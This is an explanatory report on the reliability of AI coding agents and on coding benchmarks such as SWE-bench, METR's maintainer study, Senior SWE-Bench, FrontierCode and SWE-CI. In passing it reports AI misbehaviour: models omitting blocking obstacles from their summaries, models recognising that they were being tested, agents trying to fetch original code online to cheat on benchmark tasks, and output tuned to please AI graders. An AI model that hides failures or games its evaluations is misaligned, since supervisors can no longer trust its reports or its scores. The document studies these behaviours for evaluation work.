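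In a large company, the right solution to a coding problem depends largely on old decisions and unwritten assumptions. Mastykarz thinks this is why a model that feels magical on a weekend project can seem merely helpful there. A demo app has few constraints, and its builder can invent the architecture along the way.

This is often a shortage of information. An agent that doesn't know about a security rule may break it on every attempt, however consistently it writes code. A company can write the rule down or give the agent access to past discussions. Unwritten assumptions are harder to supply, because the people who hold them may not realise that the agent needs to be told.

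## The case that reliability depends on how the work is organised

A third group in the dispute thinks reliability is a property of the whole process that turns a request into running software, of which the model is only one part. An agent that breaks a security rule nobody told it about makes a mistake that a new employee might also make. Companies protect themselves from new employees' mistakes with written rules, tests and review, and this group thinks the same approach works for agents. If they are right, a researcher who tests a model on its own might find a large gap between capability and reliability that a well-run team using the same model hardly notices.

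*AI Doesn’t Lower Code Quality. It Exposes Process Gaps*, from the software firm Pragmatic Coders, argues that short work cycles and frequent feedback always guarded against bad assumptions rather than slow typing, and that without them faster coding "only creates faster mistakes". GitHub's *Speed is nothing without control* says the teams that succeed are those that "pair AI-driven velocity with real guardrails", and then recommends GitHub's own code quality tool. Both companies profit from this advice, so it's better to judge the position by how the checks would work than by how confident the companies are in them.

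### Preventing, catching and undoing errors

A good specification prevents some errors because the agent has less to guess. Red Hat's *Why faster coding isn’t making delivery any faster* advises developers to request refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) separately from other work, in "mechanical verifiable steps". Where possible, the agent should carry them out with an ordinary programming tool. An editor's rename command, for example, follows fixed rules, so a reviewer has less to check than if the agent had retyped every line.

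Tests and review catch errors before release, and rollback limits the harm from those that get through. A team can release a change to a few users, watch for faults and restore the previous version if any appear. A fault that reaches 1% of users for an hour does 1/2,400 as much harm, measured in user-hours, as one that reaches all users for a day. But rollback only works well for faults that show up quickly. A clumsy design isn't detected in the first hour, and once later changes depend on a faulty change, the team can't remove it without reworking those changes too.

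In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to build a variant of the Python language with virtual threads, which let a program handle very many tasks at once. He left the process to the model, which chose its own workflow, kept its own notes and handed out work to subagents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". This is what we would expect if reliability depends on how the work is organised, but it was a single run with a very ambitious goal, and the task may have been too hard for the model under any process.

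### The arithmetic of catching errors

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, and independent checks catch 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are wrong, and the checks catch all but 10 of them. If the team repairs the errors that are caught, only 1% of the changes end up wrong, although the agent still gets 10% wrong at first. Gorman's formula gives the same result, with 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of changes correct.

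Checks don't have to be very good individually to catch most errors together. If tests catch 70% of a coding model's errors and a reviewer catches 70% of the remainder, only 9% get past both. The model's developer would have to cut its error rate about tenfold to get that result without checks, and a team may find it much easier to add a check.

A checker catches fewer errors when it has the same blind spots as the author. Suppose half of the agent's errors are slips, such as using the wrong variable, and half are misreadings of the request. A second copy of the model might catch every slip but misread the request just as the first one did. It would catch only half of the errors, leaving 5% of changes wrong. Further copies wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same half.

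| Checks on an agent that errs on 10% of changes | Changes still wrong | Chance that 100 changes are all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.003% |
| Independent checks that catch 90% of errors | 1% | 37% |
| One reviewer that catches every slip and no misreading | 5% | 0.6% |
| Three such reviewers | 5% | 0.6% |
| Three reviewers that each miss a random half of the errors | 1.25% | 28% |
| One reviewer that catches every slip, plus a person who catches 60% of misreadings | 2% | 13% |

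These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a team gains more from adding a different kind of check than from duplicating one it already has. Anthropic gives its reviewing Claude instances different roles, which probably helps with some errors, but the instances may still share any blind spots from the model's training.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression, not a measurement. If he is right, an AI reviewer could catch a smaller share of errors as the model it reviews becomes more skilled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also gives some support to the argument that reliability depends on how the work is organised, because he finds the model highly useful "when you can set the situation up so wisdom is not needed".

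### Could the result beat hand-written code?

If process determines reliability, agents could produce more reliable software than people write by hand. Busy teams rarely have time to use many of the known methods for finding errors, and agents make several of those methods faster.

The simplest is to write more tests. An agent can write hundreds in the time a person needs for a few. It can also set up randomised input testing, in which a program generates thousands of inputs and checks that some rule holds for all of them. This can find mistakes like SWE-Llama's faulty Sphinx patch, which behaved as though a setting were always on. A suitable rule would be that the old and new versions must produce identical documentation when the setting is off. The program could run both versions on random documents and report any difference, so nobody would need to think of the failing case in advance.

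Agents can also make better use of full traces, which record each step a program takes and the values it handles. Few people have the patience to read millions of lines of a trace, but an agent can search them for the point where something first went wrong. Claude did something similar when it used a recording of the program's memory to find Cherny's memory leak.

This is a reasonable argument, especially since a hand-written program with few tests sets a low standard. But each technique needs a description of what the program should do. In the Sphinx example, the old version provides it. Thinslices' *Why code quality still matters in the era of AI* describes a similar case, in which an engineer used AI to modernise an old system. The engineer writes that working without safeguards was like "playing Russian roulette with your production system", and that "treating the existing behavior as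 sacred" worked. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to say what it should do.

A large test suite can hide this problem. Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Quality standards for AI-generated code* (2025) points out that even tests that run every branch of a program can't reveal a required behaviour that the program lacks. In the Astropy case, tests could have covered every line of the models' code for reading the new format without revealing that the code for writing it was missing.

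### The cost of human review

People can catch misreadings that a copy of the model would miss, but they don't gain more time for review as agents produce more. Discourse's *AI Can Code (But It Doesn’t Care About Quality)* (2026) says it is now "much easier to create than it is to edit".

Suppose a team merges 50 changes a week, 10% of them faulty before review, and careful review catches 90% of the faulty ones. On average, one faulty change gets through every two weeks. Agents then raise output to 200 changes a week, but the reviewers still have time for only 50. If only automated tests check the other 150, and they catch half of the faulty ones, about eight faulty changes get through each week. Output has risen fourfold and uncaught errors sixteenfold, although the model is no worse and the reviewers are no less careful.

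Each review may also take longer. The person who writes a change knows which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A reviewer has to work this out from the code, and if an agent wrote it, there may be no colleague who remembers. Checking unfamiliar code can therefore be harder than writing it, particularly when a small change has wide effects. *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* (Shah and Oram, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers are already complaining about the burden. One company covered by The Pragmatic Engineer now requires senior approval for junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. This means experienced engineers check the code, but it takes up the time of the people who are hardest to replace.

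Automated checks can take over some of this work, though they also raise false alarms. A check might catch 90% of bad changes and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If the agent errs on 10% of changes, the check flags two bad changes for every good one. If a better agent errs on only 1%, the check flags more than five good changes for every bad one. The check is as accurate as before, but people will be tempted to ignore its warnings. Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warns in The Pragmatic Engineer that agents are already lowering the standard for what teams ship. A team that relies on its process therefore has to keep measuring whether people still follow it.

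### Whether the agent reports its problems

A supervisor of many agents can't read everything they do and mostly relies on their summaries. Suppose an agent couldn't run an important test because a file was missing. If it mentions this, the supervisor can supply the file. If it only reports that the work is finished, the supervisor may assume that the test passed.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. It also reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

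The size of the problem is hard to judge from the press coverage. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a headline from The New Stack that Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures", and notes that the headline gives neither the comparison nor the underlying rate. A rise from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, but a rise from 20% to 40% would make the summaries nearly worthless. The rate in ordinary use could also differ from the rate in tests, because Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested (Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's system card).

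The Codex result is good evidence for the process position because the instructions changed how reliably the models reported problems, without a new model. Such evidence is valuable because the position is otherwise too easy to defend, since after any failure someone can say that a better process would have caught it. But the finding should worry teams that depend on their process. A team could upgrade to a more capable model, change nothing else and start receiving less complete reports. Teams that use the model in a different harness also don't automatically get OpenAI's added instructions.

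A team can depend less on the agent's summaries by having the harness run the tests and record the results. Owen advises developers to run the tests themselves and to look first at any changes the agent made to test files. These checks would expose a skipped test, but they wouldn't reveal that the agent had done an easier version of the task without saying so.

An honest report may also be useless to the person who receives it. Owen describes a case from Theo Browne, who tested Astra before its release and asked it to build a new game level. Two hours in, it reported that it was blocked and asked which of two cryptically named video files one of its reviewers was writing to, a question Browne had no way to answer.

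### What the process position concedes

People who think reliability depends on process accept much of what Cherny and Amodei say about capability. Checks are only worth running on work that is mostly right, since a team whose agent failed on most changes would spend most of its time rejecting them. They also agree that a better model improves the results of any given process, and that agents can do much of the checking. Anthropic's own layers of review and clean-up fit this view well. When Cherny calls coding largely solved, he is describing what a model achieves with those layers in place.

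But defenders of this position also concede the critics' main point about unsupervised work. If reliability comes from the process, a model without one isn't reliable enough for software that people depend on, and tests of bare models correctly measure how they perform in that situation. Defenders also have to accept that checking uses up some of the time agents save. They can reply that using agents is still worthwhile, but only if checks keep catching most errors as output grows and the errors they miss don't make later changes harder.

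## Whether passing the tests means a change is fit to keep

A project's own tests are usually the easiest way to check an agent's work, and SWE-bench Verified relies on them entirely. If maintainers would keep nearly every change that passes, a benchmark score is a fair guide to how useful an agent will be. METR asked maintainers whether they would keep such changes and published their answers in March 2026.

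### What maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written. Two maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a testing tool. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

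The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, on a private copy of the project in its historical state, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Nearly all the patches they saw had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections. It had first shown maintainers 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those issues.

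Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so a rejected patch isn't always bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One person made all the decisions for pytest, so a strict reviewer may explain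 part of that difference.

The correction is debatable because it assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as a good one from a person. The human patches had already been through review once, and a maintainer may have recognised some of them. METR therefore also tried a lower standard, counting any patch that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

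The reasons for rejection matter more than the number of rejections. Maintainers could say that the code was poor (for example, verbose or out of line with the project's standards), that it broke something else, or that it didn't properly fix the problem. The tests were never meant to check style, but they were meant to check whether a patch fixed the problem, and maintainers found patches from every generation of model that passed without fixing it.

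The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because patches that would once have failed the tests now drew complaints only about code quality. The gain from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The critics expect training to improve models mainly at what automatic tests reward, and this last gain fits that account poorly. GPT-5 fits it better, as its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

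METR also estimated the length of task that Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 50 minutes by the automatic grade and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers involve extrapolation because the benchmark contains few long tasks, so METR trusts only the conclusion that the automatic grade overstates the length by a lot.

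The study may understate what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents lack the ability to pass review. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI capabilities double every three to six months and that even tenfold gaps close fast at that rate. METR's own data, however, are too noisy to show whether merge rates are catching up. METR also helped the agents' scores by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real project might have required.

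I would treat the result as a measure of first drafts. A team that looked only at the draft and merged whatever passed the tests would have kept a lot of code that a maintainer would have sent back, including some that didn't work. A team that reviewed the drafts and asked for revisions would have lost time instead.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a correct patch, which makes an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI gave this as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six people reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

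The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue report doesn't mention. A correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests check its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the human pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

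The earlier estimate from Epoch AI was much lower. In 2025 Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gave 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%.

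The 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed are 16% of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. The two estimates differ partly because OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, and partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, Brand and Denain marked a task invalid in which the report is about negative hours but the tests also cover negative minutes. A careful engineer might well have handled both. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still gives the 5% to 10% estimate.

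When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

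This audit found tests that were too strict and instructions that left out requirements, but it also found tests that barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The human engineers named this last flaw as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Brand and Denain had warned of a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, citing work by Wang and colleagues in which some patches passed the benchmark but caused regressions that appeared when the researchers ran the project's whole test suite.

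### Why a 95% score needs explaining

The best scores are higher than one would expect from these audits. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed about 22 of the 500 tasks in an average run. If OpenAI is right that 82 tasks are flawed, the model must have passed at least 60 of them. Even if only 50 are flawed, the top of Epoch AI's range, it must have passed more than half of those. On SWE-bench Pro, the best published score is 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks.

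This is partly because a model can still pass a flawed task. It may happen to choose the function name that the tests expect, or infer it from the names of similar functions in the project. It may notice the two neighbouring bugs in the SymPy function and fix them unasked. Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have flaws that make them easier to pass.

The other explanation is that a model may have seen the answer in training, since the tasks come from public projects and models train on public code. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue report didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

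OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for knowledge they could only have got from training. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced some of the original fixes or issue reports. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. These demonstrations used selected tasks and don't show what share of a score comes from memory. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

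A score of 95% therefore combines real skill, good guesses about what the tests check, and some recall, in unknown proportions, so a two-point lead at the top of the table is nearly meaningless. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole rise from 33%, because most of the tasks are probably sound and agents now also pass the tests on many newer and harder tasks.

### Grading the design as well as the behaviour

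Several of those newer tasks come from Senior SWE-Bench, the benchmark whose repeated trials measured coverage and reliability separately. Snorkel AI built it with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Snorkel AI sells datasets, test environments and evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, so it benefits when current models appear to need more of these products.

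Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a talk by project lead Henry Ehrenberg, describes a benchmark of 100 tasks taken from pull requests dated February 2026 or later. Most models of the time could not have seen these pull requests in training, and Snorkel keeps half of the tasks private. The instructions read like a message from a colleague. One bug report is 549 characters long, while a SWE-bench Pro task that Snorkel picked for contrast is 5,888.

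Short instructions make the Pylint problem worse, because the agent has to choose more of the names itself. In one task, an agent adds support for multi-step jobs to a testing tool. The human author had the tool look for a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked as well. An expert therefore writes a general recipe for testing the feature, and a second AI agent reads the submitted patch and turns the recipe into tests that use the patch's names. The tests run as ordinary programs. Snorkel checks that the human solution passes them three times out of three and that an empty solution fails every time.

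A patch that passes the tests counts as a "basic" solve. To count as "tasteful", it must also meet quality standards, such as avoiding unnecessary code and following the project's conventions. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported that GPT-5.5's score fell from 56.8% to 15.9% when these standards applied, while Fable 5's fell from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put Fable 5 ahead.

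Snorkel revised the benchmark at the end of July. The later figures below come from the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*.

| Leaderboard | Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| 7 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Current | GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Current | Claude Fable 5 | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
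| Current | GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Current | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

GPT-5.5's tasteful score nearly doubled in the revision, although the model was the same. Ehrenberg had changed the judges, run three trials instead of one, counted more of the tasks and tested the leading models at several effort levels. The new judges were slightly harsher on average, so they are unlikely to have caused the increase. GPT-5.5's July score should count for less than the steadier pattern among today's best models, where a little over a third of the working solutions fall short on quality.

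In July, no agent produced a tasteful solution to about half of the tasks, which could have meant that the tasks were unfair. Snorkel tested this by giving the agents extra hints that stopped short of the answer, and the agents then solved all but about five of the tasks. So most of the difficulty seems to be in working out what a good solution would look like.

New tasks don't stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test. Ehrenberg found signs that the model had identified the test as a benchmark in 49% of Fable 5's trials, 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 2% of GPT-5.5's. In one trial, Fable 5 recognised a change to the photo application Immich and checked whether it could reach the original code online. In response, Snorkel limited internet access to approved sites and removed 12 tasks on which at least one agent had managed to cheat. The July scores in the table exclude those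 tasks.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's list

FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Its owner, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding model. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition advertised that model's score of 50.0% on its own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 open-source projects each spent more than 40 hours per task writing down their requirements. Some are "blockers", meaning that a patch that fails any one of them would not be merged, so it scores zero. Meeting the other requirements raises the score of a patch that passes every blocker. Many of the checks are mechanical. For example, one runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't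 show that the fix works.

One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and wrote the others straight to the error output. Users see the same text today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, which looks fair to me because the task was meant to put control of warnings in one place. This sort of fault would not lower a SWE-bench score but would cause trouble on a long project.

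The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also tests thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Cognition concludes that software engineering by agents is "far from solved".

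The share of Opus 5.5's patches that a maintainer would accept is probably somewhat above its 45.5% score, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks on minor points. Cognition's commercial interest doesn't seem to have skewed the ranking in its favour, since its own model fell to 23.9% on version 2.0 and dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models compared. The interest could still affect how hard the benchmark is, and outsiders can't check that because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* relies on Cognition's own results and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

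### Private company code

Senior SWE-Bench and FrontierCode both use open-source projects. Specific Labs licenses private code from companies and builds test tasks from it, so it has an interest in showing that such code is difficult. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports September 2026 tests of eight combinations of model and harness. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved 38.8% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 33.8%.

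In a sample task, the agent has to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate looked up for each customer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers must pay no tax regardless of the business. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code has to report the failure without holding up the invoice. Most of this is in the instructions, but the agent has to find out how the existing code represents it.

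Real-SWE grades whether the result works, not how well it is designed. Its low scores therefore show that agents often fail to produce a working result, at least on tasks like these. The scores are consistent with Mastykarz's argument that established companies are harder for agents to work in than new projects. However, Specific Labs did not test the agents on equally complex public tasks, so the private code itself may not be the cause. The benchmark is also small, with ten tasks that each system tried eight times, and Fable 5.1 beat Astra by four successful runs out of 80.

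### How far graders of "taste" agree with maintainers

A quality grade is useful only if it matches what the code's maintainers would decide. Snorkel AI has two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge taste by comparing each patch with an expert's solution and the surrounding code. It averages their scores and passes anything above 2 out of 5, a low bar that Ehrenberg likens to getting better than a D at school. Snorkel says it calibrated the judges against human reviewers, but gives no rate of agreement.

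The bar is low enough that agents shouldn't fail over quibbles about style, so a failure ought to mean that the code is clearly poor. But an agent can still fail wrongly if both judges make the same mistake. The judges grade against one expert's solution, so they might also mark down a good design that differs from it, much as the Pylint tests did with function names.

Cognition's grading relies more directly on maintainers, who write the criteria themselves, and uses models mainly for matters such as readability. Lu and colleagues say, based on Cognition's own analysis, that this grading makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro's. They describe the figure in one place as covering wrongly accepted patches and in another as covering both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected ones.

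The criteria may be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because Cognition found edge cases that the original had missed. In one case, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. These improvements make the test better, but they also mean that some of the human pull requests might have failed it. An agent that falls short may therefore still be doing as well as the people whose work gets merged.

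In METR's human baseline, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had once merged, so no grader will predict their decisions perfectly. To test an AI judge fairly, researchers would give it and two maintainers the same new patches, then check whether it agrees with each maintainer about as often as the maintainers agree with each other. Neither Snorkel nor Cognition reports such a comparison.

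The closest evidence comes from the SWE-bench Pro audit, where people and AI investigators examined the same suspicious tasks. The humans' judgements overlapped with the AI-assisted review's categories in 74% of cases. But OpenAI found that the humans were more than twice as likely to name weak tests, which let incomplete work through, as a task's main problem. This suggests, though only weakly, that an AI grader's mistakes may lean towards leniency, because the reviewers were judging tests rather than patches.

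Even if a benchmark's grades matched maintainers' decisions perfectly, they would not show whether a patch is hard to build on. A maintainer who rejects a patch for that reason is making a prediction, and none of these benchmarks tests it by building further on the patch.

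## Whether errors build up when an agent maintains an existing codebase

If an agent gets each change right 95% of the time, its chance of getting 20 changes in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely and that nobody repairs anything, neither of which is true of most real projects.

Errors can build up much more slowly if later changes repair some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each change has a 5% chance of breaking a sound codebase. Without repairs, the codebase has a 36% chance of still being sound after 20 changes. If each change to a broken codebase has a 5% chance of repairing it, that figure rises to 56%, and with a 50% chance of repair it rises to 91%. In the last case, repairs keep pace with new faults, so errors don't build up and the codebase is as likely to be sound after 200 changes as after 20.

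A fault can also make later changes more likely to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of changes while the code is sound, but on only half after its first fault, which nobody repairs. Its chance of success on a single change then falls from 95% on the first change to 67% on the twentieth, even though the agent is as skilled as before.

To find out how often agents repair faults, and how far faults spread, researchers have to run them through a sequence of changes.

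### SWE-CI

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 such sequences for *SWE-CI* from the histories of 68 Python projects. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and testing the program after each one.

Each task pairs a starting version of a project with a later target version, separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes). The agents get up to 20 rounds to change the starting version so that it passes the target version's tests. They don't work through the 71 commits, and the dataset's page, Skylenage's *SWE-CI*, states that the 233 days are not running time.

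In each round, an Architect agent studies the failing tests and the code, then writes one to five requirements. A Programmer agent edits the code to meet them. A separate program then runs the tests, and the Architect begins the next round with the new list of failures.

Chen and colleagues score the code after every round with a measure they call normalized change. If *s* tests pass in the starting version, *t* in the target and *n* now, the normalized change *a* is

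- a = (n − s) / (t − s), if n is at least s
- a = (n − s) / s, if n is below s

A value of 1 means that the agents have reached the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore combines the values from *N* rounds into a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where aₙ is the value after the last round

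The weight γ controls how much the later rounds count. At γ = 1 all rounds count equally, and at γ = 2 each round counts twice as much as the one before. The reasoning is that badly structured code will hold an agent back later, so results from later rounds are a better measure of maintainability.

As an invented example, suppose 40 tests pass at the start and 100 at the target, and two agents each work for three rounds.

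| | Tests passing after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | EvoScore at γ = 1 | EvoScore at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60, 80, 90 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Agent B | 85, 80, 70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Agent B starts fast and then loses ground, while agent A improves steadily. B has the higher plain average, but A scores higher once the weight γ passes about 1.12, so a modest change in γ can reverse a ranking. Real models also changed rank as Chen and colleagues raised γ, with those from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek falling and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rising.

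EvoScore can hide regressions, because it depends only on the total number of passing tests. When agent A went from 60 to 80, it might have made 25 failing tests pass and broken five others. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks on which no test that has passed later fails. It was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models they tested, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. Newer models generally did better on EvoScore than older ones from the same company.

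If rounds were independent, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 over 20 rounds would mean about a 6.7% chance of a regression in each round, and so would a rate of 0.5 over ten rounds. Stronger models finish in fewer rounds, so they have fewer chances to break something, which may explain part of the Opus models' lead.

Chen and colleagues also report that as the rounds go on, regressions become more frequent but affect fewer tests. The evidence for this is thin. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and affected fewer tests for 11, and 20 coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. Also, the tasks that reach the later rounds are the ones the agents couldn't finish early, so those rounds contain harder tasks.

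### What a regression in SWE-CI means

The zero-regression rates measure how often a model avoids breaking anything when it can't check its work, because the instructions forbid both agents to run any tests. The Programmer can read the tests but has to edit the code without trying it, so a slip that an ordinary coding agent would catch within a minute counts as a regression. The rates therefore don't show that most models ruin most projects they maintain.

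The damage may also be brief. If the Programmer breaks a test in one round, that test is on the Architect's list in the next, and the Architect can ask for a repair. Skylenage also warns that "regression" in these results doesn't imply persistent deterioration. With a zero-regression rate of 0.25, most of the projects could therefore still end up in good condition, although most models also failed to meet all the requirements on more than half of the tasks.

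The 0.25 rate also has no human baseline. Programmers who couldn't run their code would presumably break tests often too, and without knowing how often, nobody can say whether 0.25 is bad. A fair comparison would give people the same lists of requirements and ban them from testing too.

In the standard setup, one model plays both the Architect and the Programmer. If a vague requirement from the Architect leads the Programmer to break something, the result counts against the model but doesn't show which role was at fault. Researchers could separate the two by pairing every Programmer with the same Architect.

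The Architect derives the requirements from the tests of a version that people have already finished. The target is therefore as fixed as in SWE-bench, which makes the work easier than real maintenance. Chen and colleagues also chose periods when the project's dependencies stayed the same, which leaves out library upgrades, a routine part of maintenance.

SWE-CI also can't separate the effects of accumulated errors from the difficulty of the task. An agent may stall in round 12 because of changes it made in round 3, or because the remaining tests would have been hard anyway.

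### The same milestones, alone and in sequence

Giving an agent the same tasks twice, once starting from a sound codebase and once from the code it has already changed, can show whether its earlier errors make later tasks harder. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 98 tasks from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. The benchmark appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under its original name, *EvoClaw*.

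Each task is called a milestone and consists of related commits with a common purpose. AI agents grouped the commits this way because a single commit is often trivial and a release can contain hundreds of them. The average milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. The agents also worked out which milestones depend on which others, and used the human-written code to write a specification for each one. People then checked the specifications.

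In the sequential test, a milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. The agent keeps its own code and its memory of the session, and it can run tests. It can't revise submitted milestones, and it doesn't receive its grades. In the isolated test, the agent starts each milestone from the human developers' code.

Deng and colleagues score each milestone from two quantities. Recall measures whether the agent built what the specification required, and precision measures whether it did so without breaking other things:

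- recall = required tests fixed / required tests
- precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score is very sensitive to regressions. Milestones in Apache Dubbo, a Java framework, have on average about one test of new behaviour and 6,924 tests of existing behaviour. If an agent passes the one new test and breaks nine old ones, 99.9% of the existing tests still pass. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 2/11, or 18%, so its score is 31%.

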